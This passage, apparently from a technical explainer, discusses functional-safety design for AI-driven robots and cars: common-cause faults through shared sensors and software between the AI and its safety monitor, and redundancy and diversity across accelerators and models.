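*Shared sensors* do the same for input faults. A monitor that checks the AI's decisions against the same frozen camera image will also register the aisle as empty. The laser scanner avoids this problem because it measures distance itself, although dust or smoke may still affect both the scanner and the camera.

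*Shared software* is harder to spot. Suppose the scanner switches to a smaller protective area when the robot drives slowly, and it gets the robot's speed from the AI's computer. A fault in that computer could make it report 0.5 metres per second while the robot is moving at 1.5. The scanner, though working correctly, would then guard an area that suits a braking distance of 8 cm when the robot needs 75 cm. The scanner should get the speed from its own wheel sensor instead.

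#### Tasks without a simple check

A driverless car is harder to guard. A radar-based monitor can brake for a stationary lorry, but it can't detect a red traffic light, and stopping may be dangerous on a motorway. For tasks like these, the monitor would have to interpret the scene almost as well as the AI, which probably means running another neural network on another accelerator.

The designer then has to decide which failures the second AI component should guard against. A second chip running the same model protects against random hardware faults but repeats every mistake the model makes. Running a different model on the same chip can catch some of those mistakes, but a faulty multiplier could affect both models. Egawa and Mariani recommend combining redundancy with several kinds of diversity, including different development teams, training data, sensors and hardware.

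If a system has two AI channels and no simpler monitor behind them, the accelerators are part of the safety function. Each can be somewhat less reliable than a single accelerator would have to be, because the other can catch its errors. But together they must meet the full target for the hazard, as conventional hardware would.
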